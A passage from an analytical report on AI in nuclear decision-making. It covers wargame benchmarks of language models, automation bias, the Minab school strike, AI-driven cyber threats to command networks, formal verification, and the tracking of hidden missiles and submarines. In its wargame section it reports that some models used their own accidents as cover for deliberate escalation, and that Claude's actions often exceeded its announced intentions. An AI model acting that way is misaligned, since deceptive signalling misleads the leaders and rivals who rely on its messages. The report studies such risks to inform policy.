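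The benchmark's most useful finding is that models often change their answer when given the same prompt again. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, with rates from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency could let an aide choose which advice a leader sees. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 percent of the time in a particular crisis, an aide who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and could show the leader only that answer.

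The answers also varied with the acting state. Nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. This may be a reasonable reading of national doctrine, since some states do threaten early nuclear use, and Jensen and colleagues avoid calling it bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike significantly increased the share of nuclear answers for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

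A model's behavior in one area did not reliably predict its behavior in another. Claude's escalation was among the least forceful, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini refused about 70 percent of the time.

The multiple-choice format probably contributed to some of these results. When the researchers reran a sample of prompts with a "none of the above" option, the models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms control answers. In those answers, they mostly combined the listed choices or attached conditions, and all 14 arms control answers proposed conditional cooperation. A model that can write its advice freely may therefore be less rigid than the main results suggest.

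### What the tests say about real leaders

The New York Post reported Payne's results under a headline about "bloodthirsty AI models" more willing than people to start a nuclear war. Singer replies that AI will not be given the role it has in such tests. He argues that politicians trust their own judgment too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that autocrats do not share power. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military to suppliers, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

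Neither study compared its models with people playing the same scenarios, so neither can show whether the models were more or less warlike than a president would have been in the same position. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

The reply is less convincing about advice. Singer says leaders would not blindly follow AI against their own judgment, but a leader may have no settled judgment in the first ten minutes of a crisis. He also describes a documented tendency for leaders to fixate on the first ideas they hear. AI is fast, so its ideas could well come first, perhaps through a staff paper that doesn't disclose their source. A model that proposes nuclear threats in a fifth of its answers could then affect the decision even if nobody defers to it.

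For now, the simulations are best treated as tests of a possible adviser. They show that an AI's advice can change substantially with a deadline, a different country name or a repeat run, and that it may leave out concessions. They provide almost no evidence about how often a leader would take the advice.

### Automation bias in experiments

Measuring that requires experiments on people. In the studies by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick described earlier, volunteers followed an automated aid even when better instruments contradicted it. Experience doesn't reliably prevent this. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested professional pilots with automation that sometimes failed or gave false information. The pilots missed problems it didn't report and acted on events that hadn't happened, and some later remembered seeing confirming evidence that didn't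 exist. These false memories are the most worrying result for a nuclear crisis, because an officer who sincerely remembers a second source will tell the leader that the report is confirmed.

The public also varies in how much it trusts machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national security setting and advice from either a person or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. Singer sensibly recommends educating political and military leaders about AI, but these results suggest that a half-day briefing could make them more trusting of it.

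Heads of state have never taken part in such a test, and security professionals rarely do. Officers who train with a system for years may learn its faults, but a president may first see it during the crisis. The size of the bias in a real nuclear decision is therefore unknown, though zero would be surprising.

### Overload and speed

Paul Slovic, a psychologist known for his work on how people perceive risk, and Lin also warn that current AI could amplify people's cognitive blind spots. In an earlier chapter, Slovic and Lin (2020) wrote that people mostly rely on fast, intuitive reactions, and that these may be the worst way to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

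*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, offers some evidence for these blind spots. Several psychological mechanisms increased support for nuclear strikes, including psychic numbing, in which people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. Support also rose when people judged a strike by comparing it with an alternative. Even people who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as projected American troop deaths increased. The participants were not leaders, their choices had no real consequences, and the experiments did not test AI. But a decision-support display has to show a leader some numbers, and one that gave precise figures for American casualties and vague ones for foreign civilian casualties would probably encourage a strike.

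AI's ability to generate more options is one of its main benefits, but it can also overload a leader, partly because each option gets less time. A leader with 15 minutes can spend five minutes on each of three options, but only one minute on each of 15. With 15 options, the leader will probably let the software rank them, which can give it more influence over the choice.

Using AI to prepare responses faster has a similar problem. If both sides do it, each may feel that it has to answer faster too, and neither gains time to think. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that decision-support systems may bias leaders toward aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence from nuclear crises, and a leader with a secure second-strike capability can choose not to hurry. Chatham House raises the more basic problem that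 crisis data differ from the peacetime data a system learns from. A system that has given good advice for years could therefore give worse advice in a crisis.

### What is known about the Minab strike

The best evidence on how military staff use AI under pressure comes from a conventional attack, the strike on the elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of the public information comes from officials who spoke to reporters. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), published by the Chinese site 凤凰网, summarizes the American reporting in detail.

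According to these officials, US intelligence had identified the site as military many years earlier. Commercial satellite images later showed that its use had changed, with brightly painted walls and a soccer field visible in 2018. Some American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Before the strike, some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

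*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that investigators blamed outdated intelligence and staffing cuts as well as overreliance on AI, so its headline overstates the findings. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the school site as a target, and retired general David Petraeus's belief that a person made the final decision. The two accounts are compatible, but it remains unclear whether the strike would have happened without Maven, since a human team using the same database could have made the same mistake.

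The failure officials describe is a slightly unusual form of automation bias, in which staff apparently relied on the software for a check it may never have performed. Suppose analysts normally catch 80 percent of outdated entries, but relax and catch only 50 percent when they think the software is checking too. If the software checks nothing, the share of missed errors rises from 20 percent to 50 percent, even though a human still approves every target. Singer wrote in June that nobody had linked AI's use in the Iran war to the worries that dominate research on AI and nuclear risk, but the September reports weaken that claim.

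Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Comparing an old database entry with recent images is a good job for AI, because planners usually have time to review the result and can look at the images themselves. An AI adviser in a nuclear crisis would more often have to judge an opponent's intentions, which leaders can't check by looking at an image.

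### Designs that favor restraint

Some ways of designing decision-support systems should make a mistaken or hasty nuclear decision less likely, though the evidence for them varies widely.

The best-supported approach is to ask the model many times and show how much its answers vary, because the benchmark leaves little doubt that a single run can mislead. A display that reads "nuclear threat in 4 of 20 runs, no escalation in 11" would at least show the leader that the model's advice is inconsistent. But consistent answers don't prove good judgment. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

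Before anyone relies on a model, developers should also test it with and without deadlines, and with the country names changed. The evidence for this is Payne's result for GPT-5.2, which is striking but comes from only a few games. A related measure is to leave countdown clocks off the screen unless a physical event, such as a missile's arrival, sets the deadline.

Every list of options that an AI gives a leader could include waiting, a private message and at least one concession. People would have to require this, because Payne's models did not choose concessions even when they were available. The survey experiments suggest that the alternatives a person sees affect support for a strike, so a fuller list might help. Nobody has shown this with real commanders, and a long list adds to a leader's overload. Four or five very different options are probably better than fifteen.

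Advisers might write down their own assessment before they see the AI's. This should preserve some independent judgment and leave a record of whether the AI changed anyone's mind. But instructions alone may not be enough. In the study of pilots, those who felt personally accountable for their use of automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but trying to create that feeling by imposing accountability did not significantly improve performance.

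Finally, AI could help rivals talk to each other. The hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 carried written messages, which gave each side time to translate and think before it replied. AI translation could shorten the delay and flag ambiguous phrases before a message is sent. CATALINK, a proposal from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, would give the leaders of nuclear states a simple, secure way to exchange messages even if ordinary communications failed. CATALINK doesn't depend on AI, which is an advantage when a leader needs to be sure that a message came from the other leader. Singer notes that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

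Payne's games show why a channel like this could be valuable and why it might fail. After an accidental escalation, the opponent saw only the more extreme action and could not know it was unintended. A trusted message could have explained the accident. But some models treated their own accidents as cover for deliberate escalation, and Claude's middle-level actions were more aggressive than its announced intentions 70 percent of the time. A leader who lets AI draft messages to a rival would need to make sure they are true, because a rival who has been deceived once may not believe a later explanation of a real accident.

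## Protecting nuclear command networks from faults and intrusion

Messages between rival leaders are useful only if they arrive unaltered, as are the warnings and orders that travel over a state's own nuclear command (NC3) networks. AI can help engineers find flaws in those networks before intruders do, but it can also help intruders find them.

An intruder probably couldn't launch a missile by hacking alone. Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that in every known command system, a launch order passes down a chain of people whose job includes preventing unauthorized launches. But an intrusion or a fault could help start a nuclear war by changing what leaders believe.

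### What an intruder or a fault could do

If a state's early warning system fails during a crisis, its leaders may not know whether a component broke or an opponent disabled the system before attacking. An intruder inside the network might also forge a warning. This could be harder to dismiss than a bad sensor reading because it could reach several command posts at once and make independent sensors appear to agree.

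Leaders may also fear that an order to retaliate will never reach the crews. In the earlier example of a secure second strike, striking first made sense only if a leader was more than 90 percent sure of being attacked. If that leader believed there was an even chance of blocking the opponent's order to retaliate, the expected retaliation would halve and the threshold would fall to 45 percent, just as it would if the opponent had half as many surviving weapons.

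Few attackers could be that confident. They can't rehearse against the live network, and a routine update might close their way in without their knowing. But the victim doesn't know how good the intruder's access is either, and may assume the worst. The victim also can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack, because both may begin with the same access. A frightened government might adopt launch on warning, or let commanders launch without further orders. So an intrusion can raise the risk of war even if the intruder only wanted information.

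### Finding flaws and proving their absence

AI is already helping engineers find flaws in ordinary software. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. This use of AI meets most of Lin's conditions for lower risk because companies do the same work, engineers can usually confirm that a flaw is real, and they have time to review a fix before installing it.

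Formal verification can show that a program has no flaws of a particular kind, which finding many flaws can't do. Engineers write a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, then construct a mathematical proof that the code complies. A small program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof. AI suits this work because the checker rejects every invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense, as Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction*.

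Labor used to be the obstacle to formally verifying software. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much faster approach, in which its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of reusable code) in a project with the company Theorem.

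The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that software converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash, whereas a test can try only some of the possible inputs. The proofs totaled about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 lines for each machine instruction in a typical program. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

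The proofs apply to compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs, so they also cover mistakes made in compiling the program. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test entry points and show that, in a modeled computing environment, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

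### How far this is from a safe command system

Attackers often break into computers by exploiting memory errors, so ruling those errors out would be valuable. But a program can run without crashing and still give a wrong answer. In 1980, a faulty chip at NORAD put false missile counts into correctly formatted messages. A proof that the receiving software would never crash could still have been valid during that failure. Such proofs also assume that the hardware works as modeled, so they don't cover failures like that chip's.

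Claude's proofs cover each library only as the test programs use it, and a larger program might use it differently. Anthropic's test programs also run one sequence of instructions at a time. A warning center handles many streams of data at once, and some errors appear only when two events happen in a particular order.

Size is another obstacle to formal verification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes codebases of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk candidates for verification with AI, but says that verifying even these is likely to take a lot of resources. It recommends developing other protections for larger systems.

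Proofs about code also don't stop someone from logging in with a stolen password. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that AI models from four companies (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most of these break-ins used basic methods, such as logging in with exposed credentials.

The hardest part may be deciding what to prove. Engineers could specify that a program must never pass on a launch order without valid codes, and perhaps prove that it never will, but they could not prove that a system will report an attack only when there is one, because that depends on the world outside the computer. A realistic goal is to verify a few small, critical programs, such as one that checks codes or one that matches every missile on a display to a sensor detection. Galois' *You Can’t Patch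 Your Way Out of This* argues that proving flaws absent is better than racing to patch them. Galois sells this kind of work, but there is a good case for its argument when applied to programs like these.

### Monitoring the network and controlling access

The kind of anomaly detection described earlier for faulty sensors can also alert staff to unusual traffic on a command network. Futurescot reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) hopes to go further, with "red" AI agents that search for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain breaches in real time.

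Containing a breach can mean disconnecting part of the network. An AI agent that wrongly disconnected a radar would deprive the state it was protecting of warning data, and an intruder might deliberately provoke that mistake. On a warning network, an agent that alerts a person is much safer than one that disconnects equipment itself, at least until automated defenses have a long record of working reliably on other networks.

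The US military's Personnel Reliability Program requires officials to continuously evaluate people who work with nuclear weapons and their command systems. Grounds for removal include financial problems, criminal conduct, substance misuse and security violations. Lin suggests that AI could help control access by going through the large volume of incoming information about them and flagging items for a person to review.

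Suppose that 10 people in a hypothetical workforce of 20,000 are a real danger, and that the software flags 8 of them along with 1 percent of everyone else. Reviewers would have about 208 cases to check instead of 20,000, but only about 4 percent of the people flagged would be dangerous. If officials removed everyone on the list, they would lose many reliable staff, and others might start hiding illnesses or debts.

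Lin also proposes using AI to confirm people's identities from patterns such as the way they walk. But if the software wrongly rejected 1 percent of authorized officers, a task requiring two officers would fail about 2 percent of the time. The military would need another way to admit the rejected officers, which an impostor could try to exploit.

### Cheaper attacks and risky repairs

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on November 24, describes a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness and said that established security practices would prevent nearly all of the attacks. The attacks were easy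 to detect, though future tools may be stealthier.

None of this concerned nuclear networks, and a competent nuclear command should already follow those practices. But some flaws in old military software may have survived only because nobody had time to look for them, and AI reduces the effort of looking. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) similarly warns that years of underinvestment have left British organizations with old weaknesses that AI can find.

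A week after its November post, the NCSC issued a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that the test had no planted flaw, so the models had to work out how to get through on their own. The NCSC advised organizations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours.

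Patching within hours would be dangerous for a nuclear command. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes an outage on November 17 in a network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped find those flaws. The Trump administration said there was no indication that this outage and others that month were linked or the work of attackers.

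Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that banks, too, blamed hurried repairs. The public statements are less clear. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug, and Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. Microsoft traced the outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing months earlier, in the summer. A similar defect in a command network might appear only in a crisis, when traffic is heaviest.

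In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hurried fix has a 2 percent chance of causing an outage, and three months of testing would cut that to 0.2 percent. If an intruder has a 0.1 percent chance of exploiting the flaw in each month of testing, waiting carries a total risk of 0.5 percent and is clearly better. If AI made exploitation ten times as likely, waiting would carry a risk of 3.2 percent, and hurrying would be better if an outage and an intrusion were equally harmful. Either way, a military can limit the damage by updating one backup system at a time, so that a bad fix can't disable them all.

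### Who gains during the transition

AI will probably help attackers first. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) summarizes an argument for this by David Chismon of the NCSC. An attacker mostly faces technical questions, such as whether a weakness can be exploited, and AI can test the answers repeatedly. A defender needs money, permission to change the system, and a time to take it offline, none of which AI provides.

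Nuclear commands may have less trouble getting money than most organizations, but they also have more reason to insist on slow testing and approval. Suppose a system has 20 hidden flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and the defender has already fixed it with probability *d*. If these chances are independent, the attacker has at least one usable flaw with probability

1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))²⁰.

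| Situation (invented numbers) | *a* | *d* | Chance of a usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | 5% | 50% | 40% |
| Both have AI, and the defender installs its fixes | 50% | 95% | 40% |
| Both have AI, but the new fixes await approval | 50% | 50% | Over 99% |

In the last case, the defender's AI may have found nearly all the flaws, but the network is no safer until the fixes are installed. The calculation is too pessimistic if both sides use similar models, because the attacker will tend to find flaws the defender knows about. The defender could then install the fixes for those flaws first.

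Isolation helps the defender because an attacker's AI can't keep probing a network it can't reach. But isolated networks still need software updates, maintenance equipment and sensor data, and systems that combine more data need more connections. Isolation also keeps out the defender's own AI tools, unless the state can run a capable model inside a secure facility. For very old equipment, nobody may have a precise enough model of the processor to support a proof. Governments reveal too little about their command systems to show whether the advantages outweigh the disadvantages.

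The nine nuclear states will also have unequal access to defensive AI. The United States and China have leading AI companies, while Pakistan and North Korea may have to rely on foreign models. Governments are unlikely to show their command software to a company in a rival state. They could instead run an open model on their own computers, but attackers can use the same model, and a richer opponent may have a better one.

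The states with the least protected command networks may also be the least confident in their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and Horowitz expects states that lack this confidence to accept the most dangerous kinds of automation. AI could therefore make the American network safer while raising the risk of war elsewhere. The United States would have some interest in rivals securing their command networks, since a forged warning could lead a rival to launch missiles at the United States, although American intelligence agencies might prefer to keep their access to those networks.

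### Fail-safe reviews

Governments can look for these problems through a nuclear fail-safe review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review that aims to make nuclear weapons and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. A launch in response to a forged warning would be inadvertent, since leaders would order it deliberately but in the mistaken belief that they were under attack.

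The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines three assumptions that may have guided earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can adequately test new technology. Automation bias, for example, weakens the second assumption even where officers have formal authority to reject a model's assessment.

The organization wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that account for AI, including AI outside the command system. It points out that developers of advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need both kinds of expertise.

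Such a team would probably learn more from practical tests than from a list of approved software. It could switch off an AI tool during an exercise to see whether the crews can work without it, or trace whether one faulty update could reach every command post. It should also find out who can change a model and what happens if the supplier withdraws it. Because developers update models often, a review every few years would soon be out of date, so any major change should trigger a new one.

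A state that reviewed its nuclear command network would keep most of the findings secret, which limits how much the review could reassure its rivals. But the state could begin without their agreement, and fixing a fault in its warning system would make them safer too.

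## Tracking hidden missiles and submarines

A command network can order retaliation only if some weapons survive the first attack. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, describes three ways to protect them. A state can put its weapons in hardened silos, hide them, or have so many that an attacker can't destroy them all. Hardening has lost much of its value because missiles have become more accurate. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. The American and Russian arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War, so hiding matters more. Britain relies entirely on submarines, while Russia and China have missiles on both submarines and trucks.

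### What AI adds to the search

Satellites can photograph a missile launcher, detect it with radar or pick up its radio signals, but they produce far more data than people can examine. AI can search the images for vehicles that resemble a launcher, combine weak clues from different sensors, and decide where to look next, all faster than analysts can. For example, if a satellite picks up an unusual radio signal near a missile base, software could check recent radar images to see whether a vehicle is missing and direct the next satellite to nearby roads.

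The time saved matters because a launcher can keep moving. At 60 kilometers an hour, it travels 14 kilometers during a 14-minute missile flight. If analysts first spend 30 minutes processing a sighting, the launcher could be up to 44 kilometers away when the missile arrives. The area where it might be is then about ten times as large as with instant processing.

Lieber and Press argue that better sensors and faster processing are making nuclear forces harder to hide. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. By 2017 the United States had better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and could send their data to commanders quickly. Lieber and Press also note that during parts of the Cold War, the US Navy trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. They expect the most powerful states to keep forces that could survive an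 attack, while weaker states with small arsenals struggle to do so. They also warn that further cuts in nuclear weapons could be dangerous, because an attacker would have fewer targets to destroy and would be better at finding them.

### Winter-Levy and Lalwani on the second strike

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are more confident that countries will keep the ability to launch a second strike. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they describe three ways to undermine that ability: destroy all the opponent's weapons, disable its command network, or intercept the missiles that survive. They think AI could help with all three but probably won't make any of them reliable enough.

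Disabling the command network may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after determining that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate.

An attacker also couldn't rehearse a strike on every submarine and launcher at once. Lalwani asks whether a president would be certain enough to attack if an AI system appeared to have located all of China's nuclear weapons. The opponent would keep changing how it hides its forces, often by simple means, but this assumes it has time to adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that very fast AI progress could create a dangerous period before the opponent adapts, and Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could make a first strike possible.

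### Missiles on trucks

The company Planet has 21 SkySat satellites that can photograph a given place about six times a day, and it plans to raise this to as many as 30 times a day, according to Fetter and Sankaran's *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024). But these satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which on average occur together over land only about 30 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four would have been visible at the same time less than 1 percent of the year.

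Radar works at night and through clouds. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites that would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and operate for 20 years. The system could have produced detailed images of a given area 20 to 40 percent of the time, with an average response time of seven minutes. Coverage 75 percent of the time would have required 88 satellites. In a doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald (2021) simulated tracking mobile launchers and found that it would take 50 or more satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars.

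Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. The Finnish company ICEYE builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. They survey only about a hundredth as much area as the large satellites in the 2007 study, but Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could provide persistent coverage.

The software would still have to distinguish launchers from other vehicles. There may be a million other vehicles for each launcher, so if the software misidentified just 0.01 percent of them as launchers, it could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. A second look would help only if the software made different mistakes each time, but a truck that looks like a launcher once will probably look like one again. The software may also overstate its accuracy. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognize a missile seen at an oblique angle, then tested it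 on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25 percent of the time but reported a 90 percent success rate.

The defender can make tracking harder by hanging nets over roads, parking launchers in tunnels or building decoys. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like one of the hundreds of thousands of ordinary semi-trucks on Soviet highways. Tunnels can defeat even continuous tracking. If a launcher and nine similar trucks enter a tunnel and ten vehicles come out, the tracker has to follow all ten. MacDonald concluded that radar satellites are unlikely to threaten mobile missiles seriously, because defenders have countermeasures that are cheap or already available.

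Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, also doubted that radar satellites could keep track of China's launchers. But he calculated that if the United States knew where 20 of them were at the start of a war, it had enough warheads to destroy them all, even if they kept driving for the 14 minutes before the warheads arrived. This weakens Horowitz's point that a mobile missile can still move after someone locates it, because moving helps much less against an attacker that has enough warheads to hit the whole area than against one that uses only a few.

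### Submarines at sea

American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometers of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. Radar waves don't travel far through seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, which usually gives only a rough location. At their peak, networks of fixed underwater microphones such as the American SOSUS could place a submarine only within a radius of about 97 kilometers, according to Finabel (2026), a European land-forces organization. Aircraft then had to search an area about the size of Belgium.

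A submarine's steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that conventional magnetic sensors can detect a well-protected submarine from a few hundred meters away. Quantum sensors might extend this range to a few kilometers, or to 10 kilometers at the theoretical limit. With a range of 5 kilometers, scanning the American patrol area once a day would take 10,000 drones flying continuously, or 100,000 underwater drones. Even then, a submarine moving at 5 knots could travel about 220 kilometers before the next scan.

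Radar satellites might detect waves of 10 to 20 centimeters above a fast submarine near the surface, if their operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 meters makes no detectable waves.

AI could help most in finding submarines by improving passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI for passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains that better software has limits because reporting fainter sounds also produces more false alarms, and because the ocean distorts sound unpredictably. Submarines have become so quiet that the range of passive sonar appears to be shrinking despite better processing. Nuclear submarines occasionally collide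 because neither detects the other.

The Australian National University report *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) concludes that keeping submarines hidden may become an "insuperable" task by the 2050s. Stefanick, by contrast, expects submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. His view is more convincing for those 20 years because it rests on known limits of detection, but a forecast for the 2050s has to allow for sensors that nobody has built yet.

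These conclusions apply best to American submarines. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, and leaving their home waters would take them past US allies. They therefore patrol much smaller areas near home, called bastions, where aircraft, ships and mines can protect them. American attack submarines are the main threat to them there, but the US Navy had only 50 in 2022, compared with 96 in 1985. Clark and Walton warn that Russian and Chinese sensor networks in the bastions could prevent American submarines from tracking missile submarines there. In *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe China's network as part of a larger project with five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space. These sensors could help China hunt American submarines in the western Pacific, but they are probably more useful for protecting its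 own.

### Finding one weapon and destroying them all

A photograph of a launcher shows where it was at one moment. To attack it later, a state has to keep track of it or find it again. If a tracking system has a 1 percent chance of losing each launcher in any hour, it will have lost about half of them after three days, unless it finds some again.

A disarming attack also has to destroy all the weapons at nearly the same time, because any that survive could be used to retaliate. The table uses invented numbers to show how hard this is against 50 hidden launchers, assuming the attacker has the same independent chance of locating and destroying each one.

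| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 50 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 95% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 |

The real chances would not be independent, because a defender who has found a way to fool the attacker's software could save many launchers at once. An attacker who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of such a trick can't be more than 90 percent sure of success, however well the software performs in tests. Missing a submarine would be especially dangerous, since Winter-Levy says one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

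Strategists disagree about whether an attack that leaves some of the enemy's nuclear weapons intact is worth anything. Many academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the rest could still devastate the United States. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, explains that optimists often go further and argue that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

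This disagreement affects how much partial tracking harms crisis stability. In the earlier example, halving the retaliation also halved the threshold for striking first. But halving the number of surviving weapons may not halve the damage, because the first few warheads could destroy the largest cities. If the damage from retaliation fell only from 90 to 80 percent of the damage from being struck first, the threshold would fall from 90 to 80 percent too. Better tracking could still make a first strike more tempting, but by much less than in the earlier example.

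### Using AI to hide weapons

AI can also help the defender. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that it could improve military deception enough to offset advances in surveillance. He also suggests that some problems in finding hidden forces may be too complex for even very advanced AI to solve.

Some of this deception would be fairly cheap. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one and use generative AI to produce convincing radio traffic. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes how underwater drones might change their sound and other signals to imitate a missile submarine, and how AI might insert fake images into an opponent's satellite feed.

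A defender can also exploit weaknesses in the search software. Researchers have repeatedly found that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. The same changes often fool other classifiers, so the defender can develop them on its own software without access to the attacker's. Neither side has a method that always works. For deterrence, this favors the defender, who only has to create doubt in an attacker that needs near certainty.

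Geist writes that a world where deception dominates doesn't fit Western ideas of strategic stability, but that the consequences are "far from obvious." A state that can't locate its rival's weapons has less reason to strike first, but it also can't count them with confidence, so it may build more of its own or spy more aggressively. Tampering with a rival's satellite feed is much riskier than faking an image to hide a launcher, because the rival could mistake the tampering for the start of an attack.

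### What frightened states might do

Geist and Lohn warned that a rival's AI can be destabilizing even if it doesn't work. Better software is harder for a government to detect than new satellites. Winter-Levy notes that the United States could use AI to process data it already collects without its rivals noticing. Those rivals might then fail to respond to a real threat, or respond to one that doesn't exist.

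A state that fears a rival can find its missiles might adopt launch on warning, which would raise the risk from false alarms even if the rival could never have found them. It might also let lower-ranking commanders launch without further orders, in case an attack kills its leaders. This makes retaliation more certain but gives more people the ability to start a nuclear war by mistake. Other precautions carry smaller risks. Launchers that drive faster are harder to target but more likely to crash. Crews that use their radios less are harder to locate, but they are also harder to reach with a correction.

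A country that fears its weapons can be tracked could also build more of them and spread them over more places, as Lieber told Inside Science. China may have around 1,500 warheads by 2035, according to a projection cited by Schwartz and Horowitz. Fear of American surveillance could be one reason, but China has others, including American missile defenses. A larger force is harder to destroy in a first strike, which can make a crisis more stable, but it can also lead rivals to build more weapons. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats the search for mobile missiles as part of a possible new arms race.

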